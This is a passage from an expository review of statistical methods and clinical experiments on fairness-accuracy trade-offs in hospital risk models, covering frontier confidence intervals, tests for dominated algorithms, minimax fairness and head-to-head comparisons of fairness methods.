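of the accuracy measured on n patients. With 1,000 patients and α = 0.05, δ is 4.3 percentage points. The inequality holds for any classifier and any sample size, but it assumes the worst about the variance, so the interval is about twice as wide as the ordinary one for P. It is hardly usable for the gap in a small hospital. It allows an error of 0.15 in group A's true positive rate and 0.21 in group B's, so P's true gap could be anything from zero to 0.56. Taufiq and colleagues also calculate narrower intervals, for instance with Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, or the bootstrap, which resamples the data.

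P's own performance sets the upper edge of the interval around the curve. If the hospital is confident that P's accuracy is at least 83.3% and its gap at most 0.36, it can be equally confident that the smallest achievable gap at 83.3% accuracy is at most 0.36, because P achieves it. This holds even if P is a poor classifier, although the limit is then loose. A rival whose point lies above the edge, with a larger gap at the same accuracy, is probably suboptimal.

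The lower edge is much less reliable, because it depends on how far Taufiq and colleagues' main model falls short of the best possible one. They estimate this shortfall by training two more models separately. If either beats the main model, they move the lower edge down by the largest shortfall, as they did for 2 of their 12 curves. If the main model is close to optimal, a point below the lower edge is unlikely to be real. Otherwise, the point could be an advance or come from a different type of model. On the two tabular datasets, the main model was a logistic regression, and gradient boosting might well do better. The 95% guarantee also applies to only one point of the curve at a time, so a developer who checks 40 points should expect some false alarms.

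Taufiq and colleagues applied the intervals to existing methods on census, reoffending and celebrity-photo data and on online comments. None of the data were clinical. The table shows how many of each method's results lay above the upper edge, first taking those results at face value and then allowing for their own sampling error:

| Method | Above the interval | Above it after allowing for the method's own error |
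|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% | 20% |
| Randomized threshold optimizer (post-processing) | 35% | 23% |
| Log-sigmoid penalty | 33% | 25% |
| Reductions | 21% | 18% |
| Linear penalty | 14% | 11% |
| Kernel density penalty | 3% | 0% |
| Separate models with the main model's penalty | 2% | 2% |

Taufiq and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar, but more than half of the apparent failures of adversarial training disappeared under the stricter standard. That standard should also have reduced the share of results below the interval, but the share rose for three methods, so the two columns may not be strictly comparable. The poor result for a post-processing method seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt. Taufiq and colleagues did not unprocess the models, so a difference in the underlying risk scores may explain part of the poor result.

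Sample size may explain some of the differences between datasets. With demographic parity as the measure, all the adversarial training results lay above the interval on the census data, where about 4,900 people were available for calculating it. None did on the reoffending data, where about 600 were available. The method may have worked better on the reoffending data, but a smaller sample also widens the interval and makes suboptimal results harder to detect, so the lack of such a finding is only weak evidence in the method's favor.

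A hospital that has recorded the group of only a few patients could train a model to guess the group of the others. Taufiq and colleagues tried this with 50 known records and at least 2,000 guessed ones, and the resulting intervals were badly wrong when the guesses were less than 90% accurate. Their correction uses the 50 known records to estimate how much the guesses distort the gap, and widens the interval to account for that distortion.

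### Testing whether an algorithm can be improved

Auerbach and colleagues ask a narrower question: can anyone show that a particular algorithm, already in use, is FA-dominated? Their null hypothesis is that no permitted algorithm dominates it in this sense. The test has five steps:

1. Split the patients at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Use the training half to find a candidate algorithm, by any method.
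3. On the test half, test separately whether the candidate is more accurate for group A, whether it is more accurate for group B, and whether its gap is smaller. The p-value for the split is the largest of the three.
4. Repeat the first three steps several times with new splits.
5. Take the median p-value and reject the null hypothesis if it is below α/2, which is 0.025 for a 5% test.

The three tests do not need the correction usually made for the extra chances of a false positive, because all three must reject. If the candidate is not an improvement, it fails on at least one of the three counts, and the test for that count wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time. All three therefore wrongly reject together at most 5% of the time. Requiring all three to reject reduces power, however. If each test had an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, and the tests were independent, all three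 would succeed only 51% of the time.

The p-values come from the bootstrap, which draws patients with replacement from the test half to form a sample of the same size, recalculates both algorithms' results on that sample, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the recalculated differences between the algorithms shows how much the difference varies by chance. Because each sample is used to evaluate both algorithms, the bootstrap keeps the advantage of a paired comparison. It also works for positive predictive value and other ratios without a new formula for each.

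The bootstrap can be unreliable when a gap is close to zero, because the gap is an absolute value, which has a kink at zero. Auerbach and colleagues prove that this does not cause extra false positives, provided the existing algorithm has a gap. The test can wrongly find the candidate fairer only when the candidate's true gap is at least as large as the existing one, which puts it well away from zero. In their simulations, the test was slightly less likely to detect a nearly perfect candidate with samples of 100 and 200, but not with 400.

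The hospital can also test whether some algorithm achieves an improvement of a chosen size, such as reducing the gap by at least a quarter while lowering neither group's accuracy by more than 1%. Many hospitals would care more about this than about whether both groups gain a tiny amount of accuracy.

### Why repeated splits deter manipulation

With a single split, the p-value depends partly on which patients land in which half. An analyst who wants to reject the null hypothesis can keep splitting until a p-value falls below 0.05 and report only that one. If the splits were independent, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one such p-value even with no real improvement. Someone bringing a discrimination complaint may have a motive to do this.

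With a median, at least half of the splits must reject, so one lucky split is not enough. The threshold of α/2 keeps the overall chance of a false rejection at or below α. For α = 0.05, each split wrongly rejects with probability 0.025, so on average 2.5% of the splits reject. Half or more of them can reject at most 5% of the time, since otherwise the average would be higher than 2.5%. This holds however similar the splits are.

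Auerbach and colleagues model the problem as a game in which an analyst can secretly repeat the whole procedure, but each repetition reduces the analyst's net gain. They prove that the median p-value across enough splits is harder to manipulate than the p-value from a single split. Seven splits are enough for a 5% test if the p-values are independent. The chance that four or more of the seven wrongly reject is then about 1 in 78,000, so the analyst has little to gain by repeating the procedure. Real splits reuse the same patients, so their results tend to agree and a false positive is more likely. The proof doesn't specify how many splits are enough in that case.

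The median protects only against repeated splitting. An analyst could still try ten fairness measures, or ten ways of finding a candidate, run the full procedure on each and report only the one that worked. Preventing this requires choosing the fairness measure and the way of finding a candidate before the analysis.

### What the test's result means

Rejecting the null hypothesis is strong evidence even if the search for a candidate was crude. Auerbach and colleagues, for example, rejected it for a commercial algorithm at a large hospital. Their result doesn't identify a single replacement, because each split of the data produces a different candidate. If the hospital needs one, they suggest applying the same search to all the data.

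A failure to reject does not prove that an algorithm is on the frontier. There may be too few patients to confirm an improvement that exists, or the search may have missed an improvement that another method would find. In the invented hospital, the test half would contain only about 50 cases from group A and 25 from group B, which raises the standard error of P's gap to 0.11. With enough data, the test will detect any improvement that exists, but only if the search method is guaranteed to find one eventually.

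A developer can use the same procedure to compare two fairness methods, with the old method's classifier as the existing algorithm and the new method as the search. Auerbach and colleagues note that overall accuracy can replace the separate accuracies of the two groups, which turns the procedure into a test of ordinary dominance. To compare whole frontiers, the developer could repeat the procedure at five gap limits chosen in advance. To claim that the new method wins at all five, the developer can run each test at the usual 5% level, for the same reason that the three tests need no correction. To claim only that it wins at one or more of the five, the developer needs a stricter level for each test, such as 1%.

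### Estimating the frontier itself

Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, avoid the search for a candidate by estimating the limit for all algorithms at once. They use Liang and colleagues' plot of one group's error against the other's, on which the achievable points form a convex set. Suppose errors in group A count twice as much as errors in group B. The best decision for each patient is the one with the lower expected weighted error, and averaging over patients gives the lowest weighted total that any algorithm can reach. The points on the plot with this total form a straight line that the achievable set touches but does not cross. Repeating the calculation for every weighting, including negative ones, gives enough lines to enclose the set exactly. Together, these limits are called the set's support function.

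Liu and Molinari prove that their estimate of the support function converges to the true one, and they derive the distribution of its error in large samples. This lets them test whether a given algorithm is on the frontier. If it is, a straight line can separate the achievable set from the region of points that would improve on the algorithm. Otherwise the two overlap, so no such line exists. The test statistic measures how close the estimates come to allowing a separating line.

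Liu and Molinari also test whether the inputs are strictly group-balanced, the case in which Liang and colleagues found that a ban on using group identity harms every regulator. They estimate both groups' errors under each group's best algorithm, take the difference between the groups under each algorithm, and multiply the two differences. A clearly negative product means that each group has the lower error under its own best algorithm, so the regulator should not impose a ban. They also estimate the distance from an algorithm to the fairest point on the frontier.

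Unlike the procedure of Auerbach and colleagues, these tests do not depend on how well someone searched for an alternative, but they need stronger assumptions about the data. The inputs must be continuous, whereas clinical records contain many yes-or-no entries, such as diagnoses. Liu and Molinari suggest adding a little random noise to such inputs. Their main estimator also requires the expected loss to be a very smooth function of the inputs. With ten inputs, the expected loss must be differentiable 15 times, which nobody could check in practice. Liu and Molinari say that other estimators can be used instead, under adapted conditions. Auerbach and colleagues add that the method requires the same measure for accuracy and fairness, and cannot handle a limit on capacity, such as a fixed number of places in a care programme.

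### Errors from limited training data

A small sample also affects the classifier itself, since a model trained on other patients would have made different decisions. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study this effect for linear regression when one model must serve two groups. A planner chooses how much weight to give each group's error, which determines a target model on the frontier, and then estimates that model from limited data. The estimated model's weighted error is never lower than the target's, but estimation can raise one group's error while lowering the other's. A hospital that gives two groups equal weight may therefore end up with a model that in effect favours one of them, and this will be hard to detect from the total error.

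Fallah and colleagues also derive bounds for the whole frontier at once. Their bound on the distance between the intended and actual errors shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many patients. If a hospital has records of 10,000 patients from one group and 400 from the other, then, ignoring constants, the larger group contributes 1/√10,000 = 0.01 to the bound and the smaller group contributes 1/√400 = 0.05. Adding 10,000 patients from the larger group would reduce the total by 0.003, while adding 400 from the smaller group would reduce it by 0.015.

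The best way to divide a fixed budget between the groups depends on whether the hospital knows how the inputs are distributed in each group. If it does, perhaps from a large set of records without outcomes, it should collect more outcomes from a group that has more weight in its objective, noisier outcomes or more variable inputs. If it doesn't, and the inputs predict the outcome very differently in the two groups, it should collect similar numbers from both, even if it cares more about one. Fallah and colleagues find the same kinds of error in an approximate analysis of logistic regression, which many clinical risk scores use.

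## Training experiments on hospital records

Hospitals can rarely choose how many patients each group contributes, so developers have to find out what a fairness method can do with the records hospitals already hold. In 2020, Pfohl and colleagues trained thousands of models on three medical databases, raising a fairness penalty step by step and measuring the effect on each group.

### A sweep over three databases

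| Database | Patients | Outcomes predicted | Groups compared by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford hospitals | 198,644 | Death in hospital, stay of a week or more, readmission within 30 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |
| US insurance claims | 8,074,571 | Stay of a week or more, readmission within 30 days | Sex, age |
| Intensive care in Boston | 26,170 | Death in the unit, death in hospital, stay of over three days, stay of over seven days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |

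Pairing every outcome with every attribute gives 25 combinations. For each, Pfohl and colleagues took a neural network that they had tuned for prediction alone and retrained it to minimise loss + λR, with six versions of the penalty R. Three versions compare the groups' average scores and three compare their whole score distributions, with one of each kind for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. The weight λ took ten values from 0.001 to 10, each about 2.8 times the one before.

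Each value of λ gives one point on the method's curve. At 0.001 the model is close to the base model, and at 10 the penalty can outweigh the ordinary loss. Multiplying λ at each step covers a wide range with few models, which helps because nobody knows in advance whether most of the trade-off happens near 0.01 or near 1. The paper's charts plot performance and fairness against λ in separate panels, so a reader who wants a frontier has to pair the two values at each λ and discard the dominated points.

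These penalties act on scores rather than flags, so they are stricter than gaps defined at a single threshold. Equalized odds in this form requires the distribution of scores to be the same in every group, both among sick patients and among healthy patients. The groups must then have identical ROC curves and therefore equal AUROCs.

### What the penalties did

Before any penalty, the Stanford readmission model ranked patients much better in some groups than in others:

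| Group | Patients | Readmitted | AUROC | Average overestimate of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 29,460 | 5.4% | 0.78 | 0.7 points |
| Black | 7,813 | 5.8% | 0.66 | 0.7 points |
| Hispanic | 33,742 | 5.4% | 0.77 | 0.2 points |
| Other | 20,270 | 4.4% | 0.80 | 0.6 points |
| White | 107,359 | 4.9% | 0.71 | 0.2 points |

Pfohl and colleagues describe the calibration errors as small, which is true in absolute terms, but an overestimate of 0.7 percentage points is about an eighth of the readmission rate among Black patients.

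The AUROC of 0.66 is also less certain than it looks. The test set was a tenth of the sample and contained about 780 Black patients, of whom about 45 were readmitted. With so few readmissions, the standard error is about 0.045, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.75. The study's standard deviation doesn't include this error because it measures variation across ten models tested on the same patients.

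Penalties for equal opportunity and equalized odds lowered performance in every group, with few exceptions, and lowered it further as λ rose. Some demographic parity penalties lowered performance as much as the other two types did, while others changed it very little. One, with λ = 3.6, raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. The penalty may have stopped the network from fitting noise in a small group, but the gain could also be due to chance, given about 45 readmissions and many settings to choose from.

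Putting more weight on the equal opportunity and equalized odds penalties also worsened calibration, moving scores further from the true rates within each group. Some penalties also made the same score correspond to different risks in different groups, though when this effect was large, it was limited to a few groups. If a hospital treated everyone with a score above 10%, that cutoff would then correspond to a higher true risk in some groups than in others.

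When the groups were age bands, the strongest equal opportunity penalty on the readmission model cut the demographic parity measure from 0.041 to 0.001, but AUROC fell sharply in every band. The penalty seems to have improved parity by moving the model toward giving everyone the same score, which would achieve perfect parity without distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

In another case the penalty widened the gap it targeted. Pfohl and colleagues penalised differences between the scores of readmitted men and readmitted women, but their measure of that difference rose from 0.0056 to 0.0069 at λ = 10. The measure is the average distance each sex's scores would have to move to match those of all readmitted patients, added over the two sexes. The increase could be because the penalty used in training compared the logarithms of the scores, on which a rise from 1% to 2% counts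 as much as one from 10% to 20%, while the measure used the scores themselves. The original gap was also only about half a percentage point, which left little room to reduce it. If AUROC fell too, as it nearly always did under this kind of penalty, the base model dominates the penalised one.

### What the sweep cannot show

The sweep traces the frontier only for neural networks trained with a penalty. Every penalised model started from the same base model, so the study avoids the problem of unequal base models. But Pfohl and colleagues kept the learning rate, number of layers and similar settings that had suited the base model, which gives that model some advantage. They also warn that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off compared with training under an explicit constraint.

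A more important omission is post-processing. Setting a separate threshold for each group leaves the risk score unchanged, so it cannot affect any group's AUROC or calibration. The widespread loss of AUROC therefore comes from altering the score, which a hospital does not need to do if it only wants equal true positive rates at a single operating point. The penalties were much stricter, because satisfying them fully requires the groups to have identical ROC curves. If one group's AUROC is 0.66 and another's is 0.80, the curves can match only if training raises the first or lowers the second.

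In *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the same researchers told policymakers that every technical solution to unfairness in clinical models reduces accuracy. The experiments cannot support such a general claim. No fairness method can improve the accuracy of a model that is already as accurate as its inputs allow, but few hospital models are known to be that accurate.

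Readmission predictions do not always have a large racial gap, either. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) evaluates a gradient boosting model on 62,285 cases from MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the Boston hospital's records. AUROC ranged only from 0.683 to 0.694 across racial and ethnic groups, and was highest for Black patients, who made up 11,299 of the cases. No gap exceeded the developers' preset limits, so they applied no correction. However, the model missed between 37% and 41% of readmissions in each of these groups.

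### Helping the worst-served group

Some researchers try to improve predictions for the worst-served group instead of trying to close the gap between groups. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) replace the plot of accuracy against the gap with one that has an axis for each group, showing the model's average loss in that group. A classifier that no other dominates on these axes does "no unnecessary harm", because helping one group further would mean hurting another. From the undominated classifiers, they choose the minimax classifier, the one with the lowest loss in its worst-served group.

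With two groups, the minimax classifier is also the undominated classifier with the smallest gap in loss between groups, but with three groups the two can differ. Suppose one classifier has losses of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.30 in three groups, and another has 0.20, 0.22 and 0.32. Neither dominates the other. The second has the smaller gap between its best and worst groups (0.12 against 0.20), but the first is the minimax choice because its worst-served group has a lower loss (0.30 against 0.32).

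Martinez and colleagues find this classifier with an algorithm called APStar:

1. Give every group the same weight, and train a model to minimise the weighted sum of the group losses.
2. Measure each group's loss on validation data and note the highest.
3. Shift weight towards every group whose loss is at least as high as the lowest "worst loss" found so far.
4. Retrain with the new weights, and keep the model if its worst loss is a new low.
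5. Repeat, making smaller shifts for as long as nothing improves, up to a fixed number of rounds.

With two groups and the settings in the paper, the first shift changes the weights from 50:50 to 25:75. The algorithm converged in all their experiments, though they have no proof that it always will. It requires patients' group membership only during training, so a hospital that isn't allowed to use that information at the bedside could still use the model. The weights are a poor guide to fairness because, as Fallah and colleagues point out, adding weight to a group narrows the gap between the groups' losses only until they are equal, and then opens a gap in the other direction.

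The minimax classifier minimizes the higher of the two groups' losses, so no classifier with equal losses can have a loss below that minimum. If the minimax classifier has losses of 0.20 and 0.30, any classifier with equal losses must have a loss of at least 0.30 in both groups. Forcing equality would therefore make the first group worse off without helping the second. This can happen when the inputs are group-skewed.

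### Mortality in intensive care, group by group

Martinez and colleagues tested the method on the Boston intensive care records, predicting death from the words in clinical notes written during the first 48 hours. They divided patients into eight groups by age (under or over 55), ethnicity (white or nonwhite) and whether the patient survived. They included survival because the ordinary model did very badly for patients who died. Its accuracy was 89.5% overall but only 19.0% in the worst group. The minimax model raised accuracy in the worst group to 72.6% but lowered overall accuracy to 76.2%.

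Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2019) ran a similar experiment earlier, in *Fairness With Minimal Harm*, using a different algorithm that looks for the undominated classifier with the smallest gap. The overall results were close to the later ones, and the breakdown by group shows most clearly what changed. In the table, "equal sampling" means that each group supplied the same share of the training examples.

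| Group | Share of patients | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Smallest gap without unnecessary harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survived, under 55, nonwhite | 5.7% | 99.1% | 86.3% | 83.4% |
| Survived, under 55, white | 13.3% | 98.8% | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Survived, over 55, nonwhite | 12.9% | 97.5% | 76.5% | 71.4% |
| Survived, over 55, white | 56.7% | 97.9% | 79.0% | 74.6% |
| Died, under 55, nonwhite | 0.4% | 23.4% | 76.1% | 78.6% |
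| Died, under 55, white | 0.9% | 32.6% | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| Died, over 55, nonwhite | 1.8% | 21.4% | 66.9% | 73.3% |
| Died, over 55, white | 8.3% | 23.4% | 67.4% | 72.5% |

Accuracy among patients who died is the true positive rate, and accuracy among survivors is one minus the false positive rate. Of every 1,000 patients, 114 died. The ordinary model flagged 27 of them and raised 17 false alarms. The fairer model flagged 84 and raised 213 false alarms, so it raised between three and four extra false alarms for each extra death it predicted.

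A hospital could probably have achieved much of this gain by lowering the ordinary model's threshold from 50%. Martinez and colleagues show that when the groups are the outcomes, re-weighting an ordinary model's probabilities yields every undominated classifier. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means moving the threshold. Equal sampling is therefore a fairer comparison than ordinary training, and the gain over it is much smaller, with about six more deaths flagged and 37 more false alarms per 1,000 patients.

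The method did little for equality between demographic groups. Among patients who died, the difference between the best-served and worst-served of the four groups stayed at about 11 points. Among survivors, it grew from 1.6 points to 12. The equalized odds gap by age and ethnicity therefore rose slightly while overall accuracy fell by 14 points, so the ordinary model would dominate the fairer one on the usual plot. The reported fall in "disparity" from 81 points to 17 is also correct, but a reader could easily assume that it refers to age or ethnicity.

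### Worst-group training on a larger scale

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested whether such methods help when the groups are purely demographic. They used records of 212,140 patients at Stanford and of 21,139 and 30,680 patients in two intensive care databases. They compared ordinary training on everyone with four alternatives: training a separate model for each group, sampling the groups equally, choosing the settings that did best for the worst-served group, and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). DRO minimises the average loss under the least favourable mix of groups, so in practice it keeps moving weight to whichever group is doing worst, much as APStar does.

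With few exceptions, ordinary training was at least as good as every alternative, both overall and within each group. For predicting in-hospital death at Stanford, equal sampling improved calibration for Black patients, and training separate models improved it for the two youngest age bands. DRO across age bands generally made ranking and calibration worse, particularly for younger patients. For readmission, where the earlier sweep had found large differences in AUROC by race, no alternative improved on ordinary training.

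Part of the difficulty is deciding which group is worst served, because loss depends heavily on how common the outcome is. At Stanford, 4.1% of patients aged 75 or over died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. A model that predicted only the average risk for each age band would have a loss of 0.17 in the older band and 0.04 in the younger. A method that tries to reduce the highest group loss will therefore concentrate on the oldest patients, even if its predictions for a younger group fall further short of what the available information allows. Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting the part of the loss that comes from the outcome's frequency, and also using AUROC to identify the worst group, but neither produced consistent gains.

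These results are more compatible with the mortality experiment than they seem, because the two used different measures. The large improvement in the mortality experiment was in accuracy at a fixed threshold, and it came from flagging more of the patients who died. The Stanford comparison measured AUROC, calibration and loss, none of which depends on a threshold. It could have missed modest gains, because it used large datasets and mostly flexible models, considered one attribute at a time, and had wide intervals for small groups. The researchers concluded that a hospital wanting better predictions for a particular group may have to collect data on more patients from that group or more informative data about them.

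Work since 2025 has mostly refined the methods. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) learns hidden groups from the data, so they need not be named in advance. It also states that a low worst-group loss does not guarantee parity on any other measure. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) combines the aims of low worst-group loss and parity for medical images. In each training batch, the method finds the subgroup whose sick patients have the lowest average score and the subgroup whose healthy patients have the highest, and it penalises errors in those two subgroups.

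Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization: An Efficient Bilevel Framework*, found more direct evidence against penalties. They trained logistic regressions on US census data to predict employment, with a penalty for unfairness between similar individuals. As the penalty grew, the models moved well away from the best achievable combinations of loss for men and women, so other models could have reduced the loss for one sex without increasing it for the other. Their alternative, BADR, trains a model on a weighted sum of group losses and adjusts the weights to minimise the user's chosen fairness measure. They also criticise minimax training for concentrating on a single group when there are many. In their experiments, BADR improved the chosen measure over minimax training and equal sampling without losing accuracy on test data. Only two of their eleven datasets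 were medical, with 418 and 5,875 records, so its value for hospital records is still unknown.

BADR can narrow a gap only if there is more than one undominated classifier. Martinez and colleagues proved that when the inputs reveal a patient's group and the model is flexible enough, a single classifier gives every group its lowest possible loss. Every fairer classifier, including those on the ordinary fairness-accuracy frontier, then raises some group's loss. A classifier that is undominated on a plot of accuracy against the gap can therefore be dominated when the groups' losses are plotted against each other.

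### Is levelling down ever justified?

Philosophers use the levelling-down objection against strict egalitarians, who judge a situation only by how equal it is. Strict egalitarians must prefer everyone being equally badly off to some people being better off and nobody worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same objection to fairness methods. It argues that researchers adopted strict egalitarianism by default when they enforced parity and nothing else, and that their methods now cause avoidable harm to everyone. In the Stanford sweep, for example, most equalized odds penalties worsened predictions for every group, including the groups they were supposed to help.

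The philosopher Campbell Brown has questioned the levelling-down objection, which holds that levelling down is not better in any respect. He asks its supporters to explain what being better "in a respect" means. An egalitarian who also cares about welfare can reply that levelling down is better in one respect, equality, but worse overall. This reply may save egalitarianism as a moral view, but it gives a hospital no reason to make its predictions worse.

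The reply that reducing some gaps justifies some harm is more convincing in practice, especially when places are scarce. Suppose a care programme has 100 places, and a risk score gives 80 of them to group A and 20 to group B. Moving ten places to group B harms ten people and helps ten others, so the objection doesn't apply. Whether this redistribution is right depends on how much each of them needs the place. The objection is also weaker when the only harm is a higher error rate, as in the move from classifier P to R in the invented hospital, where the extra errors were all false alarms.

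Pure levelling down is harder to defend. A small loss for the better-served group could be worth accepting if the gap does damage that past records do not show. For instance, patients might stop coming to the hospital because they hear that a tool works badly for people like them. But accepting the loss would require evidence that the gap has this effect and that closing it would help. Martinez and colleagues leave the decision to policymakers and suggest starting from the minimax classifier, because equalizing its losses harms no group more than reaching equality any other way would. When they applied equalized odds post-processing to their mortality model, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 17.1 points to 11.4. Overall accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.4%, and accuracy in the worst-served group fell from 72.6% to 72.0%.

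## Head-to-head comparisons of fairness methods in clinical studies

Most of the hospital experiments so far compare one fairness method with ordinary training, but a hospital choosing a method needs to see several tested on the same patients. A few clinical studies since 2024 have made such comparisons, and some report enough numbers to work out which methods dominate which.

### Emergency admissions in Boston and Singapore

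Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *FAIM*, compared eight models for predicting which emergency patients doctors would admit to hospital, using records from one hospital in Boston and one in Singapore. Their own method, FAIM, generates several hundred logistic regressions with different coefficients that all predict nearly as well as the best one. Some of these models don't use race or sex as inputs. FAIM then ranks the models by fairness on validation data, and clinicians can choose one from the top of the list.

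In the table, the gap is the largest difference in true positive rate between any two combinations of race and sex. Balanced accuracy, which Chen and colleagues called macro-recall, is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate.

| Model | Boston: gap | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Singapore: gap | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.316 | 0.790 | 0.720 | 0.299 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
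| Reweighing | 0.206 | 0.789 | 0.720 | 0.244 | 0.803 | 0.731 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.159 | 0.787 | 0.718 | 0.252 | 0.803 | 0.732 |
| FAIM | 0.134 | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.234 | 0.802 | 0.733 |
| Fair-GLM (fair regression) | 0.146 | 0.786 | 0.717 | 0.260 | 0.802 | 0.732 |
| Adversarial network | 0.158 | 0.743 | 0.682 | 0.357 | 0.748 | 0.685 |
| Reductions | 0.037 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.035 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
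| Equalized-odds post-processing | 0.734 | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0.685 | 0.601 | 0.601 |

On a plot of AUROC against the gap, FAIM dominates Fair-GLM, the adversarial network and equalized-odds post-processing at both hospitals. It does not dominate ordinary regression or reweighing, which are slightly more accurate, or the reductions method, which has a much smaller gap. Five of the eight models are on the Boston frontier and four are on the Singapore frontier. FAIM is still an attractive choice in Boston, where it loses 0.004 of AUROC and cuts the gap by more than half.

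Most of that cut comes from leaving race and sex out of the FAIM model for Boston. Dropping them from an ordinary regression already narrows the gap by 0.157 of FAIM's 0.182, and the search through near-optimal models adds the remaining 0.025. FAIM's improvement over ordinary regression was statistically significant, but the main results give intervals only for AUROC, sensitivity and specificity. The difference between FAIM's gap (0.134) and Fair-GLM's (0.146) could easily be chance.

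Comparing by AUROC puts two of the methods at a disadvantage. Reductions and equalized-odds post-processing output yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, so their ROC curves have a single corner, and the area under such a curve equals the balanced accuracy. The two columns therefore match only for these methods. When all methods are measured by balanced accuracy, reductions loses 1.4 points in Boston and removes nearly nine tenths of the gap, which many hospitals would consider a good trade. In Singapore the loss is substantial, at about seven points.

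Post-processing more than doubled the gap it was supposed to close, which suggests that the method was poorly matched to this task. For example, it may have equalised rates between two broad groups, whereas the table reports results for every combination of race and sex. None of the eight models is the ordinary regression with a separate threshold for each group, the approach that did best in Cruz and Hardt's benchmarks.

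Some individual gaps also widened under FAIM, which the totals don't show. In Singapore, the false positive rates for men and women differed by 0.8 percentage points under the ordinary model and 2.7 under FAIM.

### Adjusting a model for postpartum depression

Reweighing appears in nearly all of these studies, so it helps to know what it does. It counts each training record with the weight

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

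In the invented hospital, half of the patients belong to each group. Of all patients, 15% are sick, and 5% are sick members of group B. Each sick member of group B gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.15/0.05 = 1.5, while each sick member of group A gets a weight of 0.75. The disease is then equally common in both groups in the weighted training data. This pushes scores up in group B and down in group A, which helps demographic parity but harms calibration if the disease really is rarer in group B.

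*Preparing for the bedside* (Liu, Joly and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of reweighing with two ways of removing race from a logistic regression that predicts postpartum depression at the time of birth. An urban medical centre was preparing to use the model. All the versions flagged women with a predicted risk above 30%. The centre's 2019 data covered 8,007 deliveries, with 788 diagnoses of depression. The counts and accuracies below are approximate, calculated from the published rates, and the gaps compare White with non-White women.

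| Approach | Cases found | False alarms | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 750 | 810 | 89.4% | 0.175 | 0.056 |
| Race inputs set to zero | 760 | 640 | 91.6% | 0.084 | 0.009 |
| Retrained without race | 740 | 320 | 95.4% | 0.094 | 0.045 |
| Reweighing, observed depression rates | 520 | 170 | 94.5% | 0.062 | 0.056 |
| Reweighing, published rate | 560 | 230 | 94.3% | 0.068 | 0.030 |
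| Reweighing, published rate, race removed | 570 | 240 | 94.2% | 0.075 | 0.046 |

Reweighing with the observed rates dominates the original model when the axes are accuracy and demographic parity, but it misses about 230 more women with depression. Setting the race inputs to zero dominates all five alternatives when the same predictions for the same women are plotted by true positive rate and equal opportunity gap.

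The medical centre's team preferred the model retrained without race to either of these winners, because it kept nearly all the cases and raised far fewer false alarms than the version with race set to zero. They cared more about missed cases than false alarms, since a flag leads to patient education, a social work referral or lifestyle advice. The health system's reviewers had also worried that clinicians would not know how to interpret race if the software displayed it as a leading reason for a prediction.

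The reweighed models lost a quarter of their sensitivity because their scores had shifted, so the same 30% threshold flagged fewer women. They still ranked the women about as well as the other models did, with an AUROC of 0.96 or 0.97 for all six versions. A lower threshold would probably have recovered most of the missed cases, but with more false alarms. The study supports a choice among these models at the 30% threshold. Comparing the methods themselves would require a separate threshold for each, set for instance so that every model flags the same number of women.

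The ranking also did not hold for other patients. At the medical centre, the diagnosed rate of depression had been less than half as high in non-White women as in White women, but in a research network with 37,673 deliveries the two rates were almost identical. The original model flagged both groups at similar rates in the network, but reweighing with the observed rates made it flag non-White women 35% more often than White women. An earlier study of women on Medicaid, by Park and colleagues, had ranked reweighing above removing race. The medical centre's team suggest that differences in population and intended use explain the disagreement.

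### Depression in four populations

Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, tested five methods on more varied data:

| Dataset | People | With depression | Balanced accuracy of ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| US children at risk of maltreatment, followed to 18 | 911 | 363 | 62% |
| Students in Nice | 4,184 | 528 | 62% |
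| US national health survey | 36,259 | 3,168 | 72% |
| UK Biobank volunteers | 461,033 | 18,112 | 73% |

The study combined two types of model with these datasets and with attributes such as sex, ethnicity, income and diabetes, which gave 32 scenarios. It compared methods in each scenario by their combination of balanced accuracy and equal opportunity gap. The study's own threshold method was best in 18 scenarios and reweighing in 12. A method that edits the other inputs to remove group differences was best in one, a form of post-processing that adjusts the scores was best in another, and leaving out the protected attribute was best in none.

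The winning method, a simple kind of post-processing, keeps the 50% threshold for most groups and lowers it for a disadvantaged group until that group's true positive rate matches the whole population's. Nobody in a better-served group loses a flag, so the method avoids levelling down, but it raises more false alarms in the disadvantaged group. Its success fits the theory, and this comparison is the closest these clinical studies come to testing separate thresholds. The evidence is weaker because the researchers designed the winning method themselves and because it chooses thresholds on training data, which caused problems in Narla's experiments.

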